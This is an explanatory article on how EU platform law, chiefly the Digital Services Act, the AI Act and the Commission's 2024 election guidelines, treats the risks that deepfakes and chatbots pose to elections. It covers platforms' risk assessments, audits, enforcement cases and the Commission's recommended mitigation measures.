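# How EU platform law treats generative AI risks to elections

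## The EU laws involved and whom they bind

The European Union regulates the risks that generative AI poses to elections through several laws, none of them written solely for that purpose. Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. People can use them to fake a recording of a candidate, and chatbots can give voters wrong information about polling day. Member states run their own elections under their own electoral law, so EU rules affect campaigns mostly indirectly, through the companies that carry the content or build the tools.

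The two most important laws are the Digital Services Act (DSA), which binds online services such as social networks and search engines, and the AI Act, which binds the makers of AI systems and the organisations that use them professionally. A voluntary code on disinformation and a regulation on political advertising are also relevant. *Navigating the European Union's Digital Regulatory Framework*, a study by Becker Castellaro, Lleshi and Müller for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, also includes the EU's data protection and media freedom laws among the rules that shape elections, but these have little to do with synthetic media.

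### Illegal content and lawful falsehoods

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to businesses that transmit, store or publish other people's content for users in the EU, wherever the business is based. It came into force in November 2022 and, according to European Sources Online, began to apply to all online intermediaries on 17 February 2024. Its duties grow with the role and size of the service. For example, a web host must give people a way to report illegal content, while a social network must also explain its removals and let users contest them.

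Much of this depends on what counts as illegal online. Other EU laws and the laws of the 27 member states define that. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has confirmed that the DSA does not. The principle, as the European Parliament summarised it, is that whatever is illegal offline should also be illegal online.

No EU law bans false political statements as such. A candidate may lie about a rival's tax plans, and a voter may repeat the lie, unless a national law on, for example, defamation, impersonation or electoral fraud forbids it. These laws differ considerably. A 2018 French law lets a judge order, within 48 hours, an end to the deliberate and massive spread of false claims in the three months before a national vote. Many other member states have no such procedure.

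A deepfake (an AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic) can be illegal in one EU country and lawful in another. If it breaks national law, a court or authority can order the platform to act against it. The order must cite the legal provision, identify the item and apply to no wider a territory than necessary. A platform that knows about illegal content and does not act quickly also loses its protection from liability. If the deepfake is misleading but lawful, no EU rule on illegal content requires the platform to remove it, though the platform may do so under its own terms of service. The Digital Services Act also prohibits any general duty to monitor what users post.

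National legislators have limited room to fill this gap. The DSA fully harmonises the rules for intermediaries, so member states should not add their own requirements on the matters it covers. The extent of this limit is unsettled. Peers (2026), a law professor at Royal Holloway, University of London, points out that the courts have not yet settled how the DSA relates to overlapping national laws.

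### Why only the largest services must manage systemic risks

For lawful but harmful material, the DSA instead regulates how a service works. Very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must check every year for "systemic risks", including negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes, and take measures to reduce the risks they find. They must also pay for an independent audit each year, keep a public archive of the advertisements they run, and give researchers access to data.

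The threshold of 45 million is about a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission has to adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. The count includes people who only view content as well as those with accounts. Companies report their own numbers, but the Commission can use other information if it doubts them. It then designates services that reach the threshold, and the stricter duties begin four months after it notifies the company. A service that stays below the threshold for a full year loses the designation, as the adult site Stripchat did in May 2025.

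On 24 July 2026 the European Commission listed 25 services designated under the Digital Services Act. YouTube reported the most users, with 416.6 million a month, and the adult site XNXX the fewest, with exactly 45 million. The list includes Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, as well as Wikipedia, Booking.com and several marketplaces. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. These three services have until January 2027 to comply.

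The legislators explained the cut-off in the DSA's preamble. Services this large can strongly influence public opinion, and companies generally design them around business models that often depend on advertising. Harm on these services can also reach very many people and be hard to undo. Audits and risk assessments also cost money, and the Commission presents the lighter rules for small firms as a way to help them grow.

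But the threshold is an awkward fit for elections because it measures a platform's audience across the whole EU, while most elections are national. A platform could reach every resident of Hungary, Slovakia and Austria and still have only a little over half the users needed to qualify. The messaging service Telegram, which many political channels use, was not on the July list. The coordinator in the country where a smaller platform has its EU base can still enforce the general rules, such as those on illegal content, but cannot require an assessment of the platform's effect on an election.

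### Who supervises whom

Only the Commission enforces the systemic-risk duties. *The Commission takes the lead*, a June 2026 review by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, traces this exclusive power to Article 56(2) of the DSA. Each country's national authority, its Digital Services Coordinator, supervises the platforms based there that fall below the threshold. Ireland's coordinator has an outsized role because 16 of the 25 services on the July list have their EU base there, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X.

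Coordinators also contribute to the Commission's cases. They pass on complaints, and the coordinator in a company's home country decides which independent researchers may demand the company's internal data. All coordinators sit on the European Board for Digital Services, an advisory body that the Commission consults before it decides a case. The Board also publishes a yearly report on the most prominent systemic risks. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health, the Commission can order very large services to take emergency measures, but only if the Board has recommended it.

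This structure took time to build. *Enforcing the Digital Services Act* (Car, 2024), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, described national enforcement as still very limited and reported that the Commission had begun infringement procedures against several member states. The Netherlands designated its coordinator only in February 2025, a year after the DSA began to apply in full.

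### From a request for information to a fine

A case against a very large service usually starts with a request for information. The Commission sets a deadline, and the company risks a penalty if its answer is inaccurate or incomplete. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission initiates procedures under the DSA* reported that the Commission sent such requests to several services in March 2024, asking how their risk assessments covered generative AI and the spread of false information. The Commission can also order a company to preserve evidence, as it did with TikTok in December 2024 over the Romanian presidential election. Virkkunen (2025), answering for the Commission in *Parliamentary question*, named "regulatory dialogues" with companies as another tool.

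If the Commission suspects a breach after reviewing the answers, it may open formal proceedings. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, but it transfers responsibility for the suspected breach from the national coordinator to the Commission. For example, a Dutch investigation into the sale of vapes to minors on Snapchat, which began in September 2025, became part of the Commission's case in March 2026. The DSA sets no deadline for ending formal proceedings.

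The Commission can move faster when it sees urgent harm. On 22 April 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people for watching videos, and said it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later and gave binding commitments in August.

The Commission next issues preliminary findings, which set out its provisional view of how the company has broken the law. The company may then read the case file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the Board. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, is a recent example. It concerns scam advertisements, including AI-generated ones in which public figures appear to have made money from an investment. The Commission took 31 months to reach this step after opening the proceedings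 in April 2024.

A case can then end without a finding of breach if the company offers commitments and the Commission accepts them, which makes them legally binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA* (30 November 2026), Meta promised to make it easier to report illegal content and to contest moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Meta has four months to carry out these commitments, which followed preliminary findings from October 2025.

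Otherwise the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision, with a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover and an order to change its practices. By late July 2026 it had fined three companies:

- X, €120 million in December 2025, over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data
- Temu, a marketplace, €200 million in May 2026, over a risk assessment that underestimated illegal products
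- AliExpress, another marketplace, €550 million in July 2026

None of the three fines was for failing to protect an election. A fined company must also remedy the breach, usually through an action plan that the Commission has to approve, or face periodic penalty payments. A ban is unlikely. Peers describes the threshold as very high, in essence a refusal to remove illegal content, and a court has to be involved.

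The length of a case matters as much as the size of the fine. X's case took almost two years from the opening of proceedings to the fine, and AliExpress's took 28 months, while an election campaign lasts weeks. Unless the Commission uses interim measures, a fine for what happened in one election can at best change how a platform behaves in the next.

### The AI Act, the disinformation code and the advertising regulation

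The AI Act, in force since 2024, regulates AI systems. It binds "providers", who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and "deployers", who use one professionally. A social network comes under it only for the AI it makes or uses itself. The Act bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and requires some AI-generated content, including deepfakes, to be disclosed as such. The high-risk list includes systems intended to influence how people vote. However, according to *Digital Democracy*, a timeline from the European Partnership for Democracy (a network of pro-democracy organisations), the high-risk duties do not begin when the Act generally starts to apply in 2026.

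The Code of Conduct on Disinformation began in 2018 as a set of promises by technology companies, and a stronger version followed in 2022. Signatories choose which commitments to take on, such as cutting advertising money for disinformation or acting against fake accounts and malicious deepfakes. X left in 2023. Since July 2025 the Code has had formal recognition under the DSA. Joining remains voluntary, but the yearly audit of a very large service must now cover whether it kept the commitments it signed. If a company declines an invitation to join without a proper explanation, the Commission may also weigh this against it when judging compliance.

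The regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It is meant to show people when a message is a political advertisement, who paid for it and whether the sponsor targeted them. It also restricts the use of personal data for targeting. As Becker Castellaro and colleagues explain, advertisers may use sensitive data, such as a person's political beliefs, only if that person has explicitly and separately consented to its use for political advertising. The regulation covers a synthetic video only when someone places it as a political advertisement, and it treats that video like any other.

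| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it demands on synthetic media | Binding? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Online intermediaries, with the strictest duties for very large services | Very large services must assess and reduce risks to elections; labels on deepfakes are one possible measure | Yes | Commission for systemic risks; Digital Services Coordinators for smaller platforms |
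| AI Act | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Machine-readable marking by providers; visible or audible labels on deepfakes by deployers | Yes | National authorities; the Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models |
| Code of Conduct on Disinformation | Companies and other bodies that sign it | Policies against manipulative deepfakes, for signatories that take on that commitment | No | No authority directly; auditors check very large services that signed |
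| Political advertising regulation | Sponsors, agencies and publishers of political advertisements | Nothing specific; the advertisement must show that it is political and who paid | Yes | National authorities |

Private individuals mostly fall outside all four. Someone who fakes a clip of a candidate at home and posts it under their own name has no labelling duty under the AI Act, which exempts personal, non-professional use. The advertising regulation also does not cover opinions people express in a personal capacity. The company behind the software must still mark its output, and a very large service that carries the clip must still manage risks. National law is the only recourse against the person who made the clip, and in many countries the outcome will depend on whether it defames the candidate.

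## What platforms' own risk assessments say about elections and generative AI

Since no EU rule on illegal content makes a platform remove a misleading but lawful deepfake, a lot depends on how seriously the company takes the risk. Article 34 DSA makes every very large service put its view in writing. At least once a year the company has to identify, analyse and assess the systemic risks that arise from the design of its service, from the way the service works and from what people do with it. The article names four groups of risk:

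- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as freedom of expression
- negative effects on civic discourse, electoral processes and public security
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

Article 34 requires the company's risk assessment to cover "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on elections. This includes harm that has not happened yet and harm from content that is legal or even true. The article does not mention AI. The EU adopted it in October 2022, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

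The European Board for Digital Services (2026) put some limits on this breadth in its second yearly report on systemic risks. It wrote that election risks concern the design and large-scale use of a service, not individual posts, and warned against treating the category as a catch-all for speech that makes public debate unpleasant.

Companies must also consider what raises or lowers each risk. Article 34(2) lists the recommender system (the software that decides which posts a user sees and in what order), content moderation, the terms of service and their enforcement, the selection of advertisements and the company's handling of data. It also lists deliberate manipulation of the service, for example through fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages. Several of these factors can matter at once. For example, the recommender system may spread a faked clip of a candidate before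 any moderator sees it, and the moderator may not speak the candidate's language.

A company must also do a risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks, which could include an image generator inside a social network. The DSA does not define "critical", so the company decides, at least at first, whether a launch needs an assessment. The Commission's case over Grok, the chatbot built into X, is partly about this duty.

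### From assessment to publication

Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks it has found. The company must pay particular attention to the measures' effects on fundamental rights. Article 35(1) lists eleven kinds of measure, from changes to the design of the service in point (a) to the treatment of deepfakes in point (k).

Point (k) of Article 35 is broad enough to cover a fake edited by hand. It suggests that platforms mark such items with notices people can see ("prominent markings") and give users an easy way to indicate them. But Article 35 lists only measures that a platform may need, where applicable. A platform can use other measures if they work, and a label alone will not satisfy Article 35 if the clip still misleads voters.

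An independent auditor then checks the year's work. Under Article 42 the company sends the assessment, its list of measures and the audit report to the Commission and to its home coordinator, and publishes them. In a follow-up report, due a month after the audit, the company explains what it did about the auditor's recommendations. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports*, an index page, has a separate series of files for each of these documents. It also has post-election reports, which Meta links to the Commission's election guidelines.

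These assessments reach the public late. X's third assessment, dated August 2025, covers the twelve months to the end of June (X, 2025). The public version came out that November, nine months after Germany's federal election.

### How companies arrive at a score

X says it first estimates the "inherent" risk, which is the risk if it had no safeguards. This estimate combines probability with severity, which depends on how grave the harm is, how many EU users it reaches and whether it can be undone. X then grades its safeguards and multiplies the two scores to get the "residual" risk. A high or critical result puts the risk in Tier 1, X's top priority, while a low one puts it in Tier 3.

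The grade a company gives its own safeguards can greatly change its final risk rating. In 2025 X rated the inherent risk to consumer protection, an area that includes financial scams, as high. It judged its safeguards "managed" and so rated the residual risk low. It did the same for personal data. X reported that its safeguards brought most risks down to low or medium across the 13 areas it assessed.

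X had been less reassuring in an assessment that came out in November 2024. The company acknowledged a high residual risk of disinformation, especially around elections, and cited generative AI, according to a news report excerpted in Joe.My.God.'s *X Defends Moderation Practices To EU Regulators* (2024). An investigator at the campaign group Global Witness found the admission extraordinary.

Microsoft (2025) rated Bing's residual risk for elections "Low" in both 2024 and 2025, although the search engine shows AI-written summaries above its results and offers image and video generators. In 2024, the European Commission said it suspected Bing of breaching the DSA over invented answers and deepfakes that could mislead voters. Microsoft also reported that nobody had flagged anything to Bing during four elections in the first half of 2025 through the Rapid Response System, which fact-checkers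 and civil society groups use to alert platforms to urgent election content. The lack of reports is weak evidence of low risk, because people who look for viral fakes mostly look on social media, and a wrong answer in a search summary may be seen by only one person.

The ratings of "high" for X and "Low" for Bing do not show that X is more dangerous to elections, because the two companies assessed risk differently. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) compares the methods that social media companies used in their 2024 assessments.

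| Company | What counts towards severity | Levels of severity |
|---|---|---|
| X | Scope, scale, whether the harm can be undone | 5 |
| Google | Scope, whether the harm can be undone | No scale |
| Meta | Scope, nature of the harm, who suffers it | 5 |
| TikTok | Scope, scale, nature of the harm, who suffers it | 5 |

Even when platforms use the same word, they may mean different things by it. TikTok uses "scope" for the number of people affected in the EU, while X uses it for the gravity of the harm and uses "scale" for the number of people the harm reaches. The platforms also assess probability differently. TikTok considers likelihood and past volume, Google considers likelihood and frequency, and Meta considers only likelihood.

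Measuring reach across the whole EU also works poorly for elections. A fake notice that polling day had moved could reach every voter in Malta and still reach only about one in a thousand people in the EU. X uses the number of user reports as a rough guide to how common a harm is, which it concedes is imperfect because users may report some violations more readily than others. The problem is worse with deepfakes, because people who believe a clip have no reason to report it.

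### What the assessments contain and omit

Most of the companies added little about generative AI in 2025, even though image generators had become photorealistic that year. *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA* (Bernard, 2025) compared the main social platforms' new risk assessments with the previous ones and found that only Google was an exception. The assessments mostly discussed generative AI in connection with apps that "undress" people in photos and fake versions of public figures, often in scams. They also contained less new material on election risks than the previous year's assessments.

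X's assessment has a chapter on factors that affect every kind of risk. Under design, it lists posts, live audio, Community Notes (corrections written by users) and other features, but not Grok. X is more candid about recommendations, and acknowledges that a post or account stays eligible for amplification until its systems flag it as a possible violation. This matters for elections because a fake released on the last evening of a campaign may do most of its damage before anyone flags it.

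X lists fairly standard election measures. It activated its civic integrity policy before national votes, showed users prompts with official information and set up alerts for abuse aimed at politicians. It does not accept political advertisements in the EU. In the second half of 2025, Meta began putting "AI info" labels on some video advertisements. TikTok's assessment has eight pages on elections and civic discourse, by the count of the digital rights group EFF. TikTok set up a "Mission Control Centre" after Romania's constitutional court annulled the presidential election in December 2024. Bernard thought TikTok's long account of its work in Romania was very likely a defence against the accusation that it had let Russian influence boost a far-right candidate.

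These lists are long, but hard figures are rare and need careful reading. TikTok (2025) reported in a separate update that it had banned nearly 3,000 accounts impersonating politicians, parties and governments. It also reported that 90% of its removals for breaking election and civic integrity rules happened before anyone had viewed the item, up 15 percentage points. This percentage covers only content that TikTok found and removed, so it does not measure how many fakes reached voters because TikTok missed them.

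X blacked out many of its figures. For instance, it cited the share of its enforcement that fell under its spam and platform manipulation rules as a sign of how common the problem was, but the public version omits that share. Companies may remove confidential information before they publish, sometimes for good reason, since exact detection rates could help people who run fake accounts. How much secrecy this justifies is disputed. The Commission had presumed that risk assessment reports were confidential, but the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, disagreed.

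Bernard found that Google replaced "misinformation" and "disinformation" with "misleading information" throughout its 2025 assessment and dropped several passages on election falsehoods. Meta moved its section on disinformation into one on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning groups of accounts that act together while hiding who runs them. It added that society has no consensus on what misinformation is. This position is defensible, and Meta can enforce rules on fake accounts without judging whether a political claim is true. But those rules do not cover a deepfake that a real person posts under their own name.

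Bernard linked the changes to pressure from the Trump administration, which has attacked the DSA as censorship. He also cautioned that a company may have left something out only to shorten its report. In some cases, though, the companies cut the measures as well as the text. *Elections, health, scams* (2026), by the European network of fact-checking organisations (EFCSN), reports that Google removed fact-checks from its search results after showing them more than 120 million times in six months in the EU. The network has an interest here, because its members produce fact-checks and Meta has cut what it pays them.

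The most systematic criticism comes from two advocacy groups, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Partnership for Democracy. For Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), they rated the assessments that Meta, Google, TikTok, X and LinkedIn published in November 2025, on a five-step scale from "very weak" to "very strong". Each company received four ratings:

- whether it analysed its own design as a source of risk
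- how broadly it understood civic discourse
- whether outsiders could check that its measures worked
- how open it was about its teams and the people it consulted

Of the 20 ratings, none was "strong", seven were "limited", twelve were "weak" and one, for how far outsiders could check Meta's measures, was "very weak". The ratings are the groups' own judgement, and the groups wanted companies to cover matters such as polarisation that not everyone would count as an election risk. But it is easy to confirm their finding that the companies gave no baseline figures and did not compare results with what would have happened without a measure.

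The groups' main objection is that companies blame "bad actors" and treat their recommender systems as neutral tools that outsiders misuse. X's assessment fits this description, since it presents many of the harms on X as extensions of offline risks and warns that bad actors "may stay a step ahead". The objection matters for generative AI because some people post fakes for money. EFCSN reported that one of its members had found 550 TikTok accounts with over 5,800 AI-generated videos of protests that never happened, made to attract views and qualify for TikTok's payment programme. TikTok controls that programme, whereas it does not control foreign intelligence services.

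### What auditors concluded

Under the DSA, auditors give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Meta's compliance reached 90% across the 54 sub-articles evaluated, according to MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles*. But a share like this gives the duty to reduce systemic risks the same weight as any smaller duty, so it doesn't measure compliance on elections in particular.

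The audit firm KPMG compared DSA audit reports and found that companies repeatedly had trouble with their terms and conditions, their procedures for reporting illegal content and their transparency reports. The Commission focused more on systemic risks, which were the most common subject of the 58 requests for information that KPMG counted. Fifteen of the 58 requests led to investigations. One likely reason for the difference is that auditors can easily check whether a reporting form exists, but to judge whether a measure against deepfakes was "effective" they would need a definition of success, which Article 35 does not provide.

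### The Board's two reports

The Board published its first yearly report on 18 November 2025. The official summary, carried in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, listed the impact of generative AI among the key findings. Scott (2025) noted in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* that platforms had reported to regulators a marked rise in covert foreign activity, especially during national elections. The Board also described AI in content moderation as both a source of risk and a way to reduce it.

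The second report, of 1 July 2026, has more detail. Its section on elections covers false dates for voting or registration, baseless claims of fraud, wrong instructions for postal votes, harassment of candidates and intimidation of voters. The report also says that chatbots may spread false information or be manipulated, and that generative AI makes it easier to impersonate public figures and ordinary people, which could be used to harass or intimidate voters.

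In the Board's passage on elections, all the points about AI come from civil society organisations. The Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es wrote that the risk from AI-generated disinformation had grown exponentially, and Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, reported that several chatbots had invented facts about candidates and voting. The Board also quotes X on election risks, but the quoted sentence does not mention AI. Instagram names generative AI as a trend it watches, but under public security. This fits Bernard's finding that the companies had added little on the subject.

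The European Board for Digital Services did not test any of this. It stated that its report is neither guidance nor an assessment of anyone's compliance, and that it does not give an overview of risks that have materialised, so the report does not show what has gone wrong in elections. Watolla read the same sentence about materialised risks in the first report as a sign that the Board had left out foreseeable threats. The opposite reading is more natural, since in 2026 the Board takes care to distinguish a risk of harm from harm that has occurred.

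Neither report identifies any best practices, although Article 35(2) asks for them. The Board says later editions will aim to do so. The Board may be cautious because the Commission has open cases against several of the same companies, which could cite public praise for a measure in their defence. This leaves the companies with no official view on which of their election measures are worth copying.

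### What makes a risk "systemic"

The DSA does not define "systemic" or set a threshold for it. Its preamble tells companies to consider how severe and probable a risk is. Watolla found that few companies define the term themselves, and that their definitions stay close to the law's wording.

"Systemic" can be read in at least two ways. A risk may be systemic because the platform's own systems produce or spread it, or because it threatens something as large as an election. Suppose a fake recording of a candidate reaches 100,000 people two days before a close national vote. On the second reading, the recording alone could be a systemic risk. On the first, which is closer to the Board's wording, it matters only as evidence of how the recommender system or moderation failed, and the company can answer that it was an isolated case.

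For the elections in Romania, Germany and Poland, platforms wrote in their assessments that they had effective measures against most of the risks they had identified. Outsiders rarely have the data needed to refute such claims. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* compares these claims with reports from civil society groups and the media, who often found otherwise, for instance that platforms had failed to detect political advertising. But the available data were too incomplete to show whether these failures broke the law.

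Evidence on risks to minors gives some reason to distrust the companies' own assessments. KGI's *Measuring Risk I*, by researchers at Georgetown University, compared Meta's and TikTok's EU assessments with internal documents from US lawsuits. It reported significant gaps between the companies' public claims and how they actually dealt with risks. The finding does not carry over directly to elections, and no comparable set of internal documents on elections has come out of those lawsuits.

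### Benchmarks, and the case against fixing them

Regulators in other sectors have clear benchmarks for when a system has failed. Shortly before the European Parliament vote of June 2024, the think tank CERRE, whose members include regulators and companies, tried to provide some for elections. The project's supporters included Google, Microsoft, and the French and British media regulators. The researchers, Broughton Micova and Schnurr, drew on existing election standards and on interviews and focus groups with 27 people, including election monitors and regulators.

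CERRE's *Systemic Risk in Digital Services* (2024) starts from two things voters need. They need accurate information about the process, such as when and how to vote, and they need enough information about the options, and enough opportunity for debate, to make a considered choice. From these needs the report derives 13 possible negative effects on elections, and it suggests data for measuring each over the course of an election. With such data, a regulator could check whether voters had received wrong polling dates, as well as whether the platform had a policy on polling dates. A representative of one national coordinator told the researchers that officials could check only whether the reporting met the requirements, and that they needed to go further.

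Information about the electoral process is much easier to measure than how well informed voters' choices are. A polling date is either right or wrong, but there is no agreed standard for how much debate, or how varied a news feed, makes a choice well informed. The researchers intended their benchmarks to test whether a company's measures worked, not whether it had complied with the DSA, so a company could do badly on them without breaking the law.

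The best argument for leaving the standards open is that the technology changes faster than the law. The European Board for Digital Services makes this argument about the protection of minors, crediting the flexible duty with helping enforcement keep pace with new technology. For elections, a fixed checklist from 2022 might have included deepfake videos but would probably have missed chatbots that invent polling dates. The duty now extends to ChatGPT without any amendment to Article 34. Despite their criticism, Liberties and EPD accept that the variety of the first assessments was understandable and that a rigid template might have hidden some problems.

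CERRE proposes what it calls adaptive standards to address this concern. Companies, researchers and civil society groups would agree on how much automation is acceptable in a campaign and what counts as manipulation, and revise these standards as the tools change. The approach is sensible, but getting political parties and platforms to agree on a definition of manipulation would be the slowest part.

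A narrower step would not need such an agreement. The Commission could let companies decide which risks to look for but ask them all to report the same few results, such as the number of people in each member state who saw a deepfake of a politician before the platform labelled or removed it. This figure would cover only the deepfakes that someone eventually found, but it would be comparable between platforms and between elections, whatever software made the fakes.

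## The election guidelines of 2024 and their draft revision of 2026

Article 35 DSA lets each very large service choose its own mitigation measures, and the Board has yet to name any as best practice. The Commission has offered more specific advice for elections. Under Article 35(3), it may issue guidelines that present best practices and recommend possible measures for a particular risk. It must first hold a public consultation and consider how the measures would affect fundamental rights.

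The European Commission first used this power to issue guidelines on elections. It consulted on a draft from 8 February to 7 March 2024 and received 77 replies, including from companies, campaign groups, public authorities and academics. It approved the text on 26 March, but the guidelines could apply only after formal adoption, which had to wait for the translations (Lacourt, 2024, *Guidelines for providers of VLOPs and VLOSEs*). They appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 26 April, six weeks before the European Parliament election.

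### Advice with a burden of proof

The guidelines are not binding. Companies must comply with Article 35(1), but they can do so in other ways. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) describes its recommendations as best practices "at this moment in time", with the right choice depending on the service and the risks it has found.

The Commission's press release was firmer than the guidelines. In a passage that Lacourt quotes, the Commission said that companies which do not follow the guidelines "must prove to the Commission that the measures undertaken are equally effective", a sentence that does not appear in the guidelines. If the Commission receives information that casts doubt on those measures, it can request more details or open formal proceedings. A press release cannot create a legal duty, and the Commission could fine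 a company only for breaching the DSA, not for ignoring a recommendation.

In practice the guidelines have more influence than their legal status suggests. A company that has followed them can say so when it receives a request for information, while one that has chosen other measures needs evidence that they work as well, and the published risk assessments contain little such evidence. Following the advice is therefore usually easier, even for a company that thinks it is poor. Some readers took the guidelines for law from the start. The Law Society of Ireland's *Platforms must ‘enhance electoral integrity’ under DSA*, for example, lists the recommendations as things that very large services "must" do.

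None of the three fines the Commission had imposed by late July 2026 concerned an election, so it is unclear how much departing from the guidelines would count against a company.

### Before, during and after the vote

The guidelines cover national elections and elections to the European Parliament. They extend to regional and local elections and to referendums only if the company's own risk assessment finds a risk there. Smaller platforms may use them as inspiration.

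The European Commission recommends that a company set up a clearly identifiable team before each election, with resources in proportion to the risk. The team should cover content moderation, fact-checking, cybersecurity, foreign interference and fundamental rights, and include people who know the country and its language. The company should also check how many users it has in that country, which political actors are active on the service and what manipulation it has seen there. These country-level checks would correct one weakness of the yearly risk assessments, whose EU-wide figures can hide a threat to a small country's vote.

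The special measures should be running one to six months before the electoral period and continue for at least a month after the vote. In a snap election, even the one-month minimum may be impossible. Time was also short in 2024, because the guidelines began to apply only six weeks before the European vote.

During the campaign, companies should help users find official information on how and where to vote, for example through banners, search panels or links to the electoral authority. This is probably the least controversial recommendation, because it only adds information and does not require companies to judge political claims.

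The advice on recommender systems is more tentative. Companies "should consider" giving users meaningful control over their feeds and making election disinformation less prominent, including posts that fact-checkers have found false and posts from accounts that have repeatedly spread falsehoods. Companies should also consider limiting the spread of deceptive AI-generated content and letting outsiders test the system for weaknesses. In 2024, the Commission set no timetable for these tests and did not recommend keeping a record of changes to the system.

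It also recommended policies to stop people from earning advertising money by spreading election disinformation. This does not quite fit the TikTok accounts that EFCSN described, which posted AI videos of invented protests to qualify for payments from TikTok's own programme.

A company should have an internal emergency procedure that involves senior leadership. It should rehearse the procedure and document its decisions for later review. The Commission also suggests a "follow the sun" model, in which offices around the world cover all time zones. That would matter if a fake recording of a candidate appeared at two in the morning on polling day.

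After the vote, the company should review whether its measures worked, including how quickly it responded to reports and how many people saw the content it acted on. These figures would help outsiders compare platforms, but the Commission did not recommend reporting deepfakes separately. The Commission may require the company to submit the review in confidence and recommends that it also publish a version, but set no deadline.

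The 2024 text also recommends that companies test their measures properly, for example with A/B tests, in which some users get a measure and others do not. Liberties and EPD found no such comparisons in the assessments of November 2025, so the companies either did not run the tests or did not publish the results, which suggests that the advice had little force.

### Generative AI: services that create it

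The Commission described two dangers in its section on generative AI. People can use the technology to fake statements, events or opinion polls, and the systems can produce false information that misleads voters who asked in good faith. The Commission gave separate advice to services where people can create such content and services where people can spread it. A social network with a built-in image generator should follow both sets of advice. The guidelines do not cover a standalone image generator that is not a very large service.

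For services that can create deceptive content, the European Commission recommends seven measures:

- make AI output detectable, for example through watermarks or metadata, above all when it concerns candidates, politicians or parties
- base election information on reliable sources, such as electoral authorities, and cite them accurately
- warn users that answers may contain errors and suggest that they check authoritative sources
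- test the system on election topics with internal and external experts before release, and release it in stages
- set targets for accuracy on election questions and keep monitoring the results
- block prompts that break the company's own rules on elections
- show the sources behind text answers where possible

The first measure is what the AI Act calls marking. Most of the others concern chatbots more than deepfakes, and they matter more now that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine.

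### Generative AI: services that spread it

The Commission recommends that services which create such content "have" their measures in place, but only that services which spread it "consider" theirs.

Platforms should write and enforce rules that greatly reduce the reach of AI-generated falsehoods about the electoral process, such as invented irregularities. They should explain publicly how they enforce these rules, whether by labelling, demoting or removing posts, and share information about deceptive items with fact-checkers to stop them spreading further on other platforms. They should label deepfakes clearly and give users a simple tool for labelling their own AI content. They should also test whether people notice and understand the labels, and make sure that labels stay on when items are shared. Advertisers should also have to label AI-generated content.

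To find deepfakes, platforms should look for the watermarks and metadata that AI companies put into their output. This links the two sets of advice, but the link fails if the maker of a tool adds no mark or someone strips it out. The platform then has to recognise the fake in some other way. The advice on labels covers only images, audio and video, so a platform need not label AI-written comments from fake accounts, although its rules against fake accounts should catch them.

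Both sets of advice apply only as far as technically feasible. Companies should take particular care over freedom of expression when they restrict lawful AI content that could influence voters, including parody and satire. The Commission expects a company to assess the effect on fundamental rights before deciding which kinds of deceptive AI content to ban.

In its reply to the 2024 consultation, AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based group that studies automated systems, advised against such specific measures. It argued that best practice on election risks was too complex, and changed too fast, for general instructions such as "should use watermarking". It wanted the Commission to require companies to find, use and share the best methods available before each election. The final text lists watermarks as one of the techniques companies can choose from. AlgorithmWatch had a point about the pace of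 change, but its alternative would have required companies to share research on their own weaknesses, which they have been slow to do.

### Dialogues, stress tests and the toolkit for national authorities

After the DSA began to apply to the first 19 designated services in August 2023, the Commission held "readiness dialogues" with companies. These were ad hoc meetings before particular elections, sometimes with national authorities present. There the Commission learned what each company planned to do, and it later drew on the meetings for the guidelines. It now expects very large services to take part in these dialogues.

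The Commission also offered to review a company's measures before and after an election if the company asked. Its feedback would be based on what the company told it and would not be a finding on compliance, so the Commission could still open a case over the same measures after a favourable review.

In a stress test, participants act out a crisis. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines under the DSA* (2024), the Commission planned one with major platforms for the end of April 2024 to practise using the available tools and channels together. Meta, TikTok and X had earlier asked for voluntary exercises to check whether their operations complied with the DSA.

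Digital Services Coordinators have since run activities of their own and collected the useful ones in the European Board for Digital Services' *DSA Elections Toolkit for Digital Services Coordinators* (2025), published that February. The Slovak regulator led the work, with contributions from Italy, France, Germany, Ireland and Estonia. The toolkit offers 13 optional activities in four areas: relations with the bodies involved in an election, communication and media literacy, risk monitoring, and incident response.

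Before an election, for example, a coordinator might hold a roundtable where platforms explain their plans to the electoral authority, researchers and civil society groups. It might also send candidates an information pack on how to report illegal content and appeal a platform's decision. After the election, it could send the platforms a questionnaire and publish a report.

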